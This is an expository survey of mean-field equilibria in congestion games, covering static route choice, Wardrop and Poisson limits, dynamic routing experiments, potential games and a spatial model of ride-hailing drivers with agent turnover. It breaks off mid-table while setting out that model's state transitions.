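# Mean-field equilibria in dynamic congestion games with agent turnover, and how well they approximate finite systems

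## The games and the idea of a mean-field equilibrium

In a congestion game, the payoff from a resource depends on how many agents use it. In the standard example, each driver picks a route, and the travel time on a road grows with the number of cars. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, such that no agent can gain by changing only her own. Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that a congestion game always has a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises if all agents add equally to the congestion. *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues, 2020) starts from this result.

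In dynamic congestion games, agents make repeated choices over time. *Mean Field Equilibria for Competitive Exploration in Resource Sharing Settings* (Yang, Iyer and Frazier, 2018) gives the example of ride-hailing drivers who choose which neighbourhood of a city to work in. A driver's earnings depend on the demand for rides in her neighbourhood, which rises and falls at random, and on the number of other drivers there. Every so often she decides whether to stay or try somewhere else. There is also turnover, meaning that some drivers quit for good and new ones take their places. In the simplest model of turnover, every agent remains in the system after each decision with the same survival probability γ, so the mean lifetime is 1/(1−γ) decisions.

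Nobody can solve this game exactly when there are thousands of drivers. A mean-field equilibrium replaces the game with the problem of a single driver who faces a steady population. How accurate this approximation is depends on the number of agents, the shape of the payoffs and how long agents stay.

### Why the finite game is hard

A driver sees riders and rivals only in her own neighbourhood. Whether leaving is worthwhile depends on neighbourhoods she cannot see, so she has to form beliefs about them. In a small city, she has some evidence about what they are like. For example, Yang and colleagues note that an agent who sees many newcomers arrive may infer that resources are poor elsewhere and so expect less from leaving.

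Perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the usual solution concept for games with hidden information, is demanding here. Each agent needs a strategy and, after every possible history, a belief about every unknown that affects her payoff. Her beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies, and her strategy must be a best response after every history. Two drivers waiting in the same street may have come from different parts of the city, in which case they hold different beliefs and may act differently. Each must allow for this when predicting what the other will do.

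Drivers would still face a hard problem if they could all see the whole city and based their decisions on its current state, as in a Markov perfect equilibrium. Even if only the number of drivers in each neighbourhood matters, one hundred drivers can spread over ten neighbourhoods in more than four trillion ways, and a strategy would have to prescribe an action for each arrangement at every combination of demand levels. Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub (2010), in *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players*, identify two obstacles. Such equilibria are hard to compute, and the more agents there are, the less plausible it is that each of them tracks the exact behaviour of all the rest.

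### Optimality and consistency

In a large population the random moves of individual agents tend to cancel. A mean-field equilibrium treats the cancellation as complete. Write μ for the distribution of the population over states (for the drivers, the fraction of neighbourhoods with each combination of demand and head count) and V(π, μ) for the expected lifetime payoff of one agent who uses strategy π while the population stays at μ. The population map Γ takes today's distribution to tomorrow's when everyone uses a given strategy. A pair (π\*, μ\*) is a mean-field equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

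- Optimality: V(π\*, μ\*) ≥ V(π, μ\*) for every strategy π.
- Consistency: μ\* = Γ(μ\*, π\*).

Yardim, Goldman and He (2024) give nearly the same definition in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* and call the second condition stability. At equilibrium, the strategy is optimal against a population distribution that the strategy itself produces. This distribution stays constant even as individual drivers move, quit and arrive.

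The optimality condition makes the problem simpler because the single agent takes μ\* as given and ignores her own effect on it. She therefore faces an ordinary decision problem instead of a game. A driver, for example, can compare the value of staying in a neighbourhood with a fixed value of leaving for another. Finding an equilibrium is still circular, since μ\* determines the best strategy and the strategy determines μ\*, so existence proofs usually rest on a fixed-point theorem.

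Several groups arrived at this idea separately. In economics, Jovanovic and Rosenthal (1986), in *Anonymous Sequential Games*, a working paper published in a journal in 1988, studied games in which agents respond to the distribution of the others and not to their identities. Jovanovic and Rosenthal proved that an equilibrium exists when the aggregate distribution evolves without randomness, according to Bergin and Bernhardt (1989), who extended the result to populations hit by common shocks. In control engineering, Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, looked for strategies that are optimal responses to the "mass effect" of the population and together produce it. They wanted to avoid the complexity of exact Nash strategies, which would require each agent to know the states and parameters of all the others. The name comes from the mathematicians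 Lasry and Lions (2007), who chose it in *Mean field games* by analogy with the mean-field models of statistical physics. Economists also use the term stationary equilibrium, and they call a closely related concept in finite models oblivious equilibrium.

### Lifetimes and discounting

Most of this literature assumes agents who live forever and discount the future. Agents who may leave after any decision, and who do not discount, face the same problem. Let F₁, F₂, F₃ and so on be the payoffs that an agent would collect at her successive decisions if she never left. She actually collects the payoff at decision ℓ only if she has survived the ℓ−1 decisions before it, which happens with probability γ^(ℓ−1). If survival is independent of everything else in the system, her expected lifetime total is

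E[F₁] + γE[F₂] + γ²E[F₃] + …

This is the sum that an immortal agent with discount factor γ maximises. Yang, Iyer and Frazier (2016), in an earlier version of their paper on competitive exploration, write the two sums side by side. With a payoff of 1 at every decision and γ = 0.95, the mortal agent expects to make 20 decisions and earn a total of 20, and the immortal agent's discounted sum is also 20. The equivalence requires survival to be independent of the state. If crowding drove agents out of the system, the survival probability would vary with the state, and a constant discount factor could not replace it.

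The equivalence between discounting and turnover holds for one agent's objective but not for the population. Turnover moves people around the city, which an immortal agent's discounting does not, because it removes an agent from one neighbourhood and puts a newcomer with no memory of the city in another. If γ = 0.95 and newcomers start at random places, this happens after one decision in twenty, even if every driver wants to stay where she is. In a game with turnover, a higher γ therefore gives future payoffs more weight and also slows the mixing of the population through arrivals and departures.

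### Measuring the error in a finite game

Now let N agents play the actual game, and let all of them use the mean-field strategy π\*. Write J(π, π\*) for the expected payoff of one agent who uses π while the other N−1 use π\*. The exploitability of π\* is the most that one agent can gain by deviating:

max over π of J(π, π\*) − J(π\*, π\*).

A set of strategies is an ε-Nash equilibrium if its exploitability is at most ε for every agent, and an exact Nash equilibrium if this holds with ε = 0. Exploitability has the same units as the payoff, so its size means little without knowing the size of the payoff. A possible gain of 0.1 is large in a game played once for a payoff of 1, but small for an agent who expects to collect 20 over her lifetime.

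### Two ways for a game to become large

The number of agents in a game with locations can grow in two ways. In the first, the set of locations stays fixed, and each agent's influence shrinks in proportion as the number of agents grows. Crowding then becomes predictable. If each of N drivers chooses between two roads by tossing a fair coin, the share on either road has mean 1/2 and standard deviation 1/(2√N). The standard deviation is 0.05 for a hundred drivers and 0.005 for ten thousand, and in the limit the share is constant.

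In the other limit, which Yang and colleagues use for their drivers, the numbers of agents and locations grow together while the agent density β = N/K stays fixed. The number of agents at any one location stays small and random, however large the system becomes. If agents scatter at random with a density of 2, the number at a location approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 2, so about 14% of locations are empty and another 14% hold four or more agents. These percentages are nearly the same for two thousand agents on one thousand locations as for a million agents on half a million. Strategic agents who leave crowded places change this distribution, but the number at each location still varies randomly.

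An agent's effect on others also differs between the two limits. One more car hardly matters on a road with ten thousand, but a third driver joining two others in a neighbourhood changes what everyone there earns. Most mean-field models therefore describe a single agent against the population. Yang and colleagues instead study the game among the agents at one location and treat only the other locations as the mean field.

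Randomness can also persist on a fixed network if the expected number of users of each road stays bounded. Cominetti and colleagues compare two cases on a pair of identical roads. When n drivers each carry a load of d/n, the load on each road in the symmetric equilibrium converges to the constant d/2. When each driver counts as one whole car but travels only with probability d/n, the load converges to a Poisson variable with mean d/2. They argue that the Poisson version is closer to real traffic and illustrate this with a road in Dublin, where Thursday-morning counts varied persistently from week to week over two years.

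As the number of locations grows, the fraction of them in each condition, such as high demand and three drivers, becomes predictable. This would follow from a law of large numbers if the locations were independent, but they are not quite independent, because a driver who leaves one location turns up in another. Propagation of chaos is the result that any few agents or locations in a large system become nearly independent of one another. "Chaos" here means independence, and "propagation" means that a system that starts close to independence stays close to it over time. Chaintron and Diez (2022), in *Propagation of chaos*, trace the idea to Boltzmann's assumption about colliding gas particles and to Mark Kac, who first defined it rigorously. Propagation of chaos has to be proved for each class of models, and a proof for a fixed stretch of time does not by itself cover the long run, which is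 what a stationary equilibrium describes. Yang and colleagues left the proof open for their own model.

### Three questions about finite games

It is easy to run together three separate questions about the relation between a mean-field equilibrium and a finite game.

*Near-optimality* means that the limiting strategy has small exploitability when all N agents use it. Adlakha and colleagues require a deviating agent's advantage to vanish as the number of agents grows, even if she can use any strategy, including one that tracks the whole population. They prove this under conditions that make very large states rare in equilibrium, so that no single agent (a firm, in their applications) dominates the rest.

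*Closeness of the population* means that the actual distribution stays near μ\* when all N agents use the limiting strategy. Incentives play no part in this. Whether it holds depends on how one measures distance and over how long a period.

Convergence of equilibria concerns whether some or all exact equilibria of the finite games approach the limiting equilibrium as the number of agents grows. Cominetti and colleagues prove that in congestion games played once, the random loads in every sequence of equilibria converge to the set of equilibria of the limiting game as each agent's weight shrinks to zero.

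If the finite population stays close to μ\*, it often follows that π\* is nearly optimal in the finite game. Suppose that replacing the finite population by μ\* changes an agent's payoff by at most e₁ if the agent follows π\*, and by at most e₂ if the agent deviates. Deviating gains nothing in the limiting game, by the optimality condition, so it gains at most e₁ + e₂ in the finite game. Yardim and colleagues use this argument. It doesn't show that equilibria converge, because agents in the finite game might settle on quite different strategies that are also stable.

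### Two roads and two rates

A game without time or turnover is enough to show the size and source of the error. N drivers choose between two roads. The cost of road A to each driver on it is the fraction of all drivers who take it, and the cost of road B is always 1/2. At the equilibrium of the limiting game, half of the drivers take each road, because the two costs are equal only at that split.

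With N drivers, someone who takes road A adds herself to the traffic. If each of the others takes A with probability p, her expected cost there is (1 + (N−1)p)/N. Setting this equal to 1/2 gives the symmetric equilibrium of the finite game,

p = (N−2)/(2(N−1)),

which is 0.444 for ten drivers and 0.495 for a hundred. It lies slightly below one half, since each driver now counts her own contribution.

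Suppose everyone still uses the limiting strategy, choosing a road by tossing a fair coin. A driver's expected cost is then 1/2 + 1/(2N) on road A and 1/2 on road B, so her average cost is 1/2 + 1/(4N). She would save 1/(4N) by always taking road B. This saving is the exploitability, which is 0.025 for N = 10 and 0.0025 for N = 100.

Suppose instead that road A has cost max(0, share − 1/2), where the share is the fraction of drivers using A, and road B has zero cost. An even split is again an equilibrium of the limiting game, with zero cost on both roads. In the finite game, the share on A fluctuates around one half with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√N). A driver on A incurs a cost when the share is above one half, with no offsetting gain when it is below, so by the normal approximation her average cost on A is about 0.2/√N. She takes A half of the time and could avoid this cost by always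 taking B, so the exploitability is about 0.1/√N, plus a term of order 1/N from her own effect on the share.

| Number of drivers | Exploitability when A costs its share and B costs 1/2 | Exploitability when A costs max(0, share − 1/2) and B costs 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.043 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 0.000025 | 0.0010 |

The share on road A fluctuates by the same amount in both games. With the straight-line cost, an unusually crowded day costs exactly as much extra as an unusually quiet day saves, so the fluctuations drop out of the average and only the driver's own weight of 1/N remains. A smooth but curved cost c gives the same rate. For a share S with mean m, the expected cost is approximately

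c(m) + ½ c″(m) Var(S),

and the variance of S is about 1/(4N). At a kink the second derivative does not exist and this expansion fails. The average cost then picks up the typical size of a fluctuation, which is of order 1/√N, instead of its square.

The same distinction explains why published error rates differ. Allmeier and Gast (2021), in *Mean Field and Refined Mean Field Approximations for Heterogeneous Systems*, study n interacting objects without strategic behaviour, such as items in a computer cache. They prove that the mean-field estimate of the probability of finding an object in a given state has an error of order 1/n, where earlier work on caches had only obtained bounds of order 1/√n. The rates of change in their model are polynomials in the state, so they have no kinks. The result concerns probabilities and averages; the realised population still fluctuates by about 1/√n. General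 bounds for games with N players, such as those of Yardim and colleagues, allow payoffs with kinks and are of order 1/√N at best.

The second pair of roads also shows that a nearly optimal strategy need not be a limit of symmetric equilibria. The limiting game has many equilibria, since both roads are uncongested whenever at most half the drivers take A. In the finite game, if all drivers take A with the same positive probability, more than half of them may end up there, which makes A strictly worse than B. The only symmetric equilibrium therefore has everyone on B, for every N. Tossing a fair coin is nearly optimal in a large game and keeps the share on A close to one half, but no sequence of symmetric equilibria approaches this even split. Some asymmetric equilibria do, such as those in which a fixed half of the drivers always take A. The slow rate is also specific to this equilibrium of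 the limiting game. If everyone took A with probability 0.4, both the chance of a majority on A and the exploitability would shrink exponentially as N grows.

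## Drivers choosing routes: games without turnover

Route choice is the simplest congestion game, because each driver decides once and nobody enters or leaves the system. Researchers have proved, with explicit error bounds, that the equilibria of large finite games approach those of the game with a continuum of drivers. Much less is known about traffic that builds up and clears during the trip, where the evidence for the mean-field approximation comes mainly from small computed examples.

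### One choice per driver

Rosenthal's theorem rests on a potential, a single function that falls whenever a driver makes a change that saves her time. Let n_e be the number of drivers on road e, and let c_e(k) be the cost to each driver when k of them use it. The potential is

Φ = sum over all roads e of [c_e(1) + c_e(2) + … + c_e(n_e)].

A driver who leaves road e removes the last term in its bracket, c_e(n_e), which was her cost there. If she moves to road f, she adds the term c_f(n_f + 1), which is her new cost. Every change of route therefore changes Φ by the same amount as it changes the driver's own cost. There are finitely many ways to assign drivers to routes, so at least one minimizes Φ. That assignment is an equilibrium, because any switch that lowered a driver's cost would lower Φ further. Drivers will also reach an equilibrium if they keep switching one at a time, each to a route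 that lowers her cost, because every switch lowers Φ and there are only finitely many assignments.

The argument holds only if all drivers have equal weight. If a truck counts for three cars, the sum in the bracket depends on the order in which we add the vehicles. Cominetti and colleagues cite one result that straight-line costs guarantee a potential for every combination of weights, while no wider class of cost functions does, and another that with other costs and unequal weights, every equilibrium may involve randomising.

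In 1952 John Wardrop treated traffic as a continuous flow, in which a single driver has no effect on congestion. In the mean-field equilibrium of the one-shot game, called a Wardrop equilibrium, all the routes in use between an origin and a destination take the same time, and no unused route would be faster.

The continuous game has a potential too. Suppose each driver has weight w and the cost of a road depends on the total weight on it. Multiply Rosenthal's bracket by w and let w shrink to zero. The sum then becomes the area under the cost curve between zero and the load x_e, and the potential becomes

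sum over all roads e of ∫₀^{x_e} c_e(u) du.

Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten introduced this function in 1956. If costs never fall as loads rise, minimising it is a convex problem, which computers can solve even for large networks. All Wardrop equilibria then have the same total cost, and if costs strictly increase with load, the equilibria also have the same loads.

### When each driver's weight vanishes

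Earlier convergence proofs covered drivers who can split their load over several routes, or equilibria in which nobody randomises. Cominetti and colleagues' theorem covers drivers with different weights who each take a single route and may randomise differently. It requires that the largest weight tend to zero and that the total demand between each origin and destination converge to a constant.

The proof starts from the load on a road, which is a sum of independent contributions. Its variance is therefore at most wd/4, where w is the largest weight and d is the total demand. As w goes to zero, so does the variance, and the load becomes predictable. A driver's own contribution to the load is at most w, so it also vanishes. The cost she expects on a road therefore approaches the cost at the average load, and the inequalities that define a Nash equilibrium become those that define a Wardrop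 equilibrium.

If the slopes of all cost functions lie between two positive numbers c′min and c′max, and the slopes themselves change at a rate of at most L, there is also a bound on the error. The root-mean-square distance between the random load on a road and its Wardrop load is at most θ√w, where

θ = √(d/4) + √(κd(2c′max + Ld/4)/c′min)

and κ is the largest number of roads in a route. The first term covers the random variation of the load around its average, and the second covers the gap between that average and the Wardrop load.

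Suppose there are two roads, the travel time on each equals the share of drivers using it, and N drivers of weight 1/N each choose a road by tossing a fair coin. The bound is then about 1.9/√N, almost four times the true distance of 0.5/√N, the standard deviation found earlier. The game also has equilibria in which exactly half of the drivers always take each road, and the error in those is zero.

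The bound becomes useless as c′min approaches zero, and an example by Cominetti and colleagues shows that this is not just a weakness of the proof. On a network with two origins and a smallest slope of s, the finite and Wardrop loads differ by order w/s, which grows without limit as s shrinks. Demand in the example grows faster, like w/s², so the difference still vanishes as a share of all traffic.

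These bounds concern the loads in equilibrium, not exploitability. But one of the inequalities in the proof holds for any strategies, and it also bounds the exploitability of the limiting strategy. If all drivers have the same weight w and randomise in the Wardrop proportions, none of them can save more than

κ(2c′max + Ld/4)w

by deviating. With w = d/N this is of order 1/N, the rate found earlier for smooth costs, and c′min does not appear in it. Nearly flat costs make it hard to predict where the traffic will go, but for the same reason a driver loses little by being on the wrong road.

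The approximation can still need a very large number of drivers to be accurate, according to *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (2021), and it fails if the number of drivers grows while each driver's effect on congestion does not shrink.

### When each driver rarely takes part

A model can keep each car's effect fixed but make its presence uncertain, as in the earlier example of whole cars that rarely travel. Cominetti and colleagues call this a Bernoulli congestion game. Drivers take part independently, and each chooses her route without knowing who else will be on the road. If the number of potential drivers grows and the largest participation probability u shrinks, while the expected number on the road stays near d, the Poisson limit holds on any network, not only on two identical roads.

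To find the means of these distributions, one solves a Wardrop problem with adjusted costs. The adjusted cost of a road with mean load x is

č(x) = E[c(1 + X)], where X is Poisson with mean x.

The 1 is the driver's own car, and X is the number of others. If c(k) = k, the adjusted cost is 1 + x. If c(k) = k², it is 1 + 3x + x². Using the average number of cars instead would give (1 + x)² = 1 + 2x + x², which is lower by x because it ignores the variability in the number of cars. The theorem holds for all polynomial costs but not for costs that grow as fast as k!.

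The limit is a Poisson game, a type of game Roger Myerson introduced in 1998 to study large elections. In most games with a random number of players, your own participation is evidence that the population is large. For example, if a road carries either one car or a hundred, a driver on it should suspect that it is carrying a hundred. Myerson proved that this effect is absent only when the number of players has a Poisson distribution. A participant then has the same beliefs about the other players as an outside observer has about all of them. Myerson derived Poisson games from axioms, whereas Cominetti and colleagues obtain them as limits of finite games.

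The two limits can give opposite predictions for the same roads. In a network with two outer routes, each route has one road whose travel time equals its load and one road whose travel time is always 1. A connector with zero travel time creates a middle route that uses both load-dependent roads. With a total demand of 1 and vanishing weights, everyone takes the middle route and has a travel time of 2, although an even split between the outer routes would reduce it to 1.5. If each car instead has weight 1 and a small chance of taking part, even a driver alone on a load-dependent road has a travel time of 1 there, the same as on the fixed-time road, and every other car adds to this. Nobody therefore uses the middle route, and in the limit half of the expected traffic takes each outer route, which is also the best arrangement for the drivers as a group.

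Uncertain participation doesn't always make equilibria more efficient. Suppose there are only two roads, one whose cost equals its load and one whose cost is always 2. The equilibrium minimises total cost in the limit of vanishing weights, but in the Poisson limit its total cost is 8/7 of the minimum.

Here too there is an error bound. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The distance between the actual load on a road and its Poisson limit is at most

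u + √(2κdΛ(u)/č′min),

where č′min is the smallest slope of the adjusted costs and Λ(u) is a function that shrinks in proportion to u. The bound is therefore of order √u.

Λ(u) also bounds the difference between a driver's expected cost on a road and the adjusted cost, whatever strategies the drivers use. A participating driver can therefore save at most 2κΛ(u) by deviating from the limiting strategy. If n potential drivers each take part with probability d/n, this bound is of order 1/n, even when the cost function has a kink.

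In the earlier two-road example, a kink in the cost slowed the convergence rate to 1/√N because the limiting game left out fluctuations. The Poisson limit includes them, and averaging over them makes the cost smooth.

Random participation is the static counterpart of a changing population. Different people drive each morning, and each driver plans for a random crowd. But the drivers are drawn independently each morning, so having driven yesterday doesn't make anyone more likely to drive today.

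### Traffic that moves in time

In the one-shot game, all the cars on a road slow each other down, even if they pass at different hours. Cabannes, Laurière and colleagues (2021) add time to the model in *Solving N-player dynamic routing games with congestion*. Each vehicle's state consists of the link (a one-way stretch of road) it is on, the time left before it can exit that link, and its destination.

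When a vehicle enters a link, it receives a waiting time that depends on the share of all vehicles on that link at that moment. A common choice, based on a 1964 manual of the US Bureau of Public Roads, is

t₀[1 + a(share/capacity)^b],

where t₀ is the travel time on an empty link and a and b are positive constants. The waiting time runs down to zero, and the vehicle then moves to the next link, which the driver may choose at random. She knows only the clock and her own state, and her cost is her arrival time.

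In earlier discrete-time models, vehicles crossed one link per time step and congestion only raised the cost of crossing, so a driver's cost could differ from her travel time. In this model, congestion slows the vehicles. The model is still simple, since vehicles entering a link do not slow those already on it, and a later vehicle can overtake an earlier one if the link has emptied in the meantime.

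Travel times depend on the share of players on each route, so increasing N does not make traffic heavier. Each player represents a smaller part of the same total flow, as in the limit where players' weights go to zero.

Cabannes and colleagues prove that both the finite game and the mean-field game have an equilibrium. Every link takes some minimum time to cross and the game ends at a fixed time, so a driver has finitely many routes to choose from in the mean-field game, and finitely many plans in the finite one. The probability distributions over these options form a compact, convex set. If costs vary continuously with the strategies, a standard fixed-point theorem yields a strategy that is a best response to itself. The mean-field proof also requires that drivers have finitely many start times.

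An equilibrium may not exist if travel times jump as the share of drivers on a link changes. Suppose two links connect the same two places, and each takes 1 or 2 units of time. The first takes 2 when at least half of the drivers use it, and the second takes 2 only when more than half do. If fewer than half use the first link, it is faster, and drivers on the second want to switch. If at least half use the first link, the second is faster, and drivers on the first want to switch. The mean-field game therefore has no equilibrium.

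Every finite version of this example has an equilibrium, by Rosenthal's theorem. With an even number of drivers, an equal split is an equilibrium, even though drivers on the first link take twice as long. If one of them moved to the second link, she would push its share above one half and still need 2 units of time. This effect deters switching for every N, but not in the limiting game, where a single driver has no weight. The limiting game therefore has no equilibrium for the finite equilibria to approach.

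The theorem assumes that the whole cost is continuous, which is a stronger condition than continuity of the travel time on each link. A slight change in traffic on one link can make a group of cars reach the next link just before another group instead of just after it. The next link is then emptier when the group arrives, so the group's travel time drops abruptly.

Every mean-field equilibrium in this model is also a dynamic Wardrop equilibrium, in which drivers with the same origin, destination and departure time all take equally long, whichever routes they use. The expected travel time of a randomised strategy is a weighted average of the travel times of its routes. If one of these routes took longer than another, a driver could shift probability away from it and arrive earlier on average, without changing anyone's travel time on any route. In a finite game, the *expected* travel times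 of the routes in use must also be equal, but the actual times vary with the other drivers' random choices and with the driver's own effect on traffic.

### How good the approximation was in experiments

Cabannes and colleagues tested on small networks whether the mean-field strategy becomes nearly optimal in their finite game as N grows, but they did not prove that it does. They cite such a theorem by Saldi, Başar and Raginsky for another class of games. In their tests, they measured the average saving a driver could make by deviating alone, which equals the exploitability when all drivers start in the same state.

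The first network, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, has two parallel links. One always takes 2 units of time, and the other takes 1 plus twice the share of drivers using it. At the mean-field equilibrium, half of the drivers use each link and every trip takes 2 units. Cabannes and colleagues found that the mean-field strategy is almost an equilibrium of the finite game when there are more than 20 vehicles. A direct calculation like the one for the earlier two-road example agrees with this, giving an exploitability of 1/(2N), or 0.025 for 20 vehicles.

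They also give a formula for a version in which one link always takes T/2 and the other takes T times the share of drivers using it. The saving from deviating then falls more slowly, at about 0.2T/√N, but the formula assumes that the deviating driver sees how the others have split before she picks a link. If she must commit in advance, as the definition of equilibrium requires, she saves only T/(4N).

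The second network comes from Dietrich Braess, who showed that a new road can make everyone slower. It has the same layout as the network with the free connector. Links AB and CD each take 1 plus the share of drivers using them, AC and BD take 2, and the connector BC takes 0.25. Adding the connector raises every driver's trip time from 3.5 to 3.75, with a quarter of the drivers on each outer route and half on the middle one. Cabannes and colleagues report that the mean-field strategy is almost an equilibrium with more than 30 vehicles. They call the approximation excellent when a driver could still save 0.05, about 1.3% of the trip time.

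This equilibrium, however, depends on two groups of drivers who happen to reach CD at the same time. Drivers on the middle route take 1.75 to cross AB and 0.25 to cross BC, so they reach CD at time 2, as do the drivers from AC. Both groups count towards the share on CD, which is 0.75, and both take 1.75 to cross it.

Suppose N drivers choose their routes at random in these proportions. If slightly fewer than three quarters of them take AB, the middle-route drivers reach CD first and cross it in about 1.5. If slightly more do, the drivers from AC arrive first and cross it in about 1.25. Each case occurs about half the time, however large N is. In continuous time, a driver who always takes AC and CD would need about 3.5 on average, compared with 3.625 for one who follows the mean-field strategy.

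By this calculation, the possible saving stays near 0.125, or about 3%, as N grows. The smaller figure comes from a numerical computation with adaptive time steps and may depend on how the program handles arrivals that nearly coincide. The example does not contradict the general convergence theorems, because they assume the continuity that fails here.

For the finite games, Cabannes and colleagues used counterfactual regret minimisation, an algorithm that adjusts each player's strategy based on past regrets. The time for ten iterations grew exponentially with the number of players. They solved the mean-field game with online mirror descent, which gradually shifts probability towards better actions. Its running time does not depend on the number of players, so they could solve larger cases, including an extended Braess network with 250 vehicles, two destinations and three departure times.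 In that network, vehicles with the same departure time and destination arrived together, as they should at equilibrium.

The largest case was the Sioux Falls road network, a standard benchmark with 76 links. Two groups of 7,000 vehicles crossed it in opposite directions over 100 time steps. After 100 iterations of the algorithm, a driver could still save 1.55 on a trip of about 27.5, or nearly 6%. This figure is for the mean-field game, so it measures how far the algorithm still was from equilibrium. The error from replacing 14,000 vehicles with a continuum is unknown because the finite game was too large for the same calculation.

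### Potentials and static games for moving populations

The one-shot game is simple largely because it has a potential. In *Markov Population Potential Game*, Liu, Zhang and Yao (2026) ask when a game with moving agents also has one. They consider a continuum of identical agents who move between finitely many states over a fixed number of periods. Rewards and movements may depend on the flows, meaning the fractions of agents who are in each state and take each action.

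Liu and colleagues give two conditions. The first is that rewards must be symmetric, meaning that extra flow in one state and action affects the reward in another exactly as much as extra flow there affects the reward in the first. This holds, for example, if the reward for using each road depends only on that road's traffic. Symmetry ensures that each period taken alone has a potential.

The second condition Liu and colleagues require is that extra flow have no effect, on average, on the population's movement to any state. Without this condition, an additional agent may change where the others go next, which affects the sum of the potentials in later periods. The agent ignores this effect because it falls on others. If both conditions hold, the discounted sum of the one-period potentials is a potential for the whole game, and every point that satisfies the first-order conditions for maximizing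 it is a mean-field equilibrium.

The movement condition holds if each driver goes to the link she has chosen, whatever the traffic. It fails in the model of Cabannes and colleagues, where an extra car lengthens the wait for everyone who enters the link with it. Liu and colleagues note that it may also fail in models of ride-hailing and parking search. They add that the known convergence guarantees for online mirror descent require movements that do not depend on the population. The Sioux Falls computation therefore had no such guarantee.

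When only the reward condition holds, the same optimisation still gives an approximate equilibrium, but one weaker than an ε-Nash equilibrium. Any two actions that agents use in a given state differ in value by at most ε, but an unused action could be better than both. This ε is unrelated to the number of agents, since the population is a continuum throughout.

Liu and colleagues derive two bounds on ε, one that can be computed before solving the problem and a tighter one that uses the solution. They tested both on an artificial game with six states, six actions and ten periods. The error was zero when the movement condition held and positive when it failed, but it grew little as the violation increased. The first bound was far too high. In larger artificial games, with up to 200 states and 200 actions, their algorithm met its accuracy target in two iterations, while the usual method of averaging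 successive best responses took at least 23 and sometimes more than 100. They have not yet tested their algorithm on a road network.

A different simplification applies to populations in a steady state. Elokda, Censi and Bolognani (2021), in *Dynamic population games*, study agents who move between finitely many states and discount rewards over an infinite horizon. They show that the model's mean-field equilibria, which they call stationary equilibria, are the same as the Nash equilibria of a suitably constructed static game.

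The reduction works because agents need to consider only one decision at a time. Suppose the population stays fixed and an agent cannot gain in any state by changing her action once and then returning to the common strategy. Then she cannot gain from a longer deviation either, by a standard result on decision problems with a fixed environment. The value of each single change can therefore serve as a payoff in a static game. A stationary equilibrium exists whenever rewards and movements depend continuously on the population and its strategy. Like the result on potentials, this applies to the limiting game and does not give the approximation error for a finite one.

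Elokda and colleagues keep the set of agents fixed, but they remark that one can represent entry and exit by adding a state in which an agent does not participate. This keeps the population constant, but it is not quite turnover, because an agent who expects to return from that state will count the rewards she earns afterwards, whereas one who leaves for good will not. To represent turnover, one would have to end an agent's rewards when she exits and treat the next entrant as a different agent.

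### What a fixed group of drivers leaves out

A driver in these dynamic routing games has a departure time and a destination, and she leaves the game when she arrives. The network fills up and then empties, so the equilibrium describes a single rush hour, and the best action can depend on the time of day. With turnover, newcomers replace those who leave, and the population can reach a steady state in which the time of day does not matter.

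Turnover also affects whether random imbalances persist. In the Braess network, a few extra cars on AB alter the order of arrival at CD, and no newcomers offset this before the trips end. In the Bernoulli game, each day starts afresh, so an imbalance does not carry over to the next. A population with turnover lies between these cases, because agents who stay carry one day's crowding into the next while newcomers dilute it. The survival probability determines the proportion of each.

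A commuter also has no reason to stay on a road once she can move on, unlike a taxi driver looking for passengers. Whether the taxi driver should stay where she is depends on how good the other places are and how long she expects to keep working.

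## Agents moving between locations: the model and its equilibrium

In *Mean Field Equilibria for Resource Competition in Spatial Settings* (2018), the journal version of their paper on competitive exploration, Yang, Iyer and Frazier formalize the taxi driver's problem. They prove that the limiting game, with infinitely many agents and locations, has an equilibrium. If the presence of other agents never raises an agent's payoff, there is an equilibrium in which agents leave a location once the number of agents there reaches a limit that depends on the location's resource. They have not shown that the equilibrium is unique.

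The model also describes food trucks, herders, fishing boats and people choosing which online forum to join. It extends the El Farol bar problem and its descendant, the Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem, in which agents simultaneously choose among restaurants of fixed quality and earn less at a crowded one. In Yang and colleagues' model, the quality of a place changes over time and agents decide at different moments.

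### The finite system and its limit

The finite system has K locations and N agents. Each location has a resource level z, such as the demand for rides, which takes finitely many values. The level follows a continuous-time Markov chain, so it changes from z to y at a constant rate q(z,y), regardless of its history. All locations have the same rates, their levels are independent, and the agents do not affect the levels. The last assumption suits the demand for rides better than it suits pasture, because grazing depletes pasture.

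Each agent has a clock that rings at random times at rate λ, so she waits 1/λ on average between rings. Each ring is a decision, and the following happens in order:

1. She collects a payoff F(z,n), where n is the number of agents at her location, including herself.
2. With probability 1−γ she leaves the system for good, and a new agent appears at a random location.
3. If she survives, she either stays or switches to another location, which chance picks from all the others with equal probability.

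An agent can switch locations instantly and without penalty. Whether she stays or moves, she collects her next payoff when her clock next rings, so by leaving she gives up only her current location.

The payoff function F must never be negative, must be positive for at least one combination of z and n, and must approach zero as n grows. It need not always fall as n increases. In an online forum, for instance, the payoff might rise with the first few participants and fall only once the forum becomes crowded.

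An agent sees the resource level and the number of agents only at her current location, though she remembers what she has seen elsewhere. She cannot choose her destination. In a follow-up, *Information Design in Spatial Resource Competition*, Yang, Iyer and Frazier (2019) study what a platform should tell agents about a location they cannot see, but only for a one-shot game with two locations.

As N and K grow together with the agent density β = N/K fixed, an agent who leaves a location becomes very unlikely to meet the people she left behind again. Agents arrive at any one location from a very large number of others, and rarely from any particular one, so arrivals form a Poisson process with some constant rate κ. The expected future payoff of an agent who has just decided to switch and has survived is also a constant, the switching payoff V_sw. Yang and colleagues define the limiting model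 by the Poisson arrivals and the constant switching payoff, and do not derive either from the finite system.

Two constants therefore stand for the rest of the world, and a single location is enough to describe the model. Suppose that every agent there stays with probability ξ(z,n) if she survives a decision in state (z,n). The state then changes at these rates:

| Event | New state | Rate |
|---|---|---|
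| The resource level changes to y | (y, n) | q(z,y) |
| An agent arrives | (z, n+1) | κ |
| An agent departs | (z, n−1) | λn(1−γξ(z,n)) |

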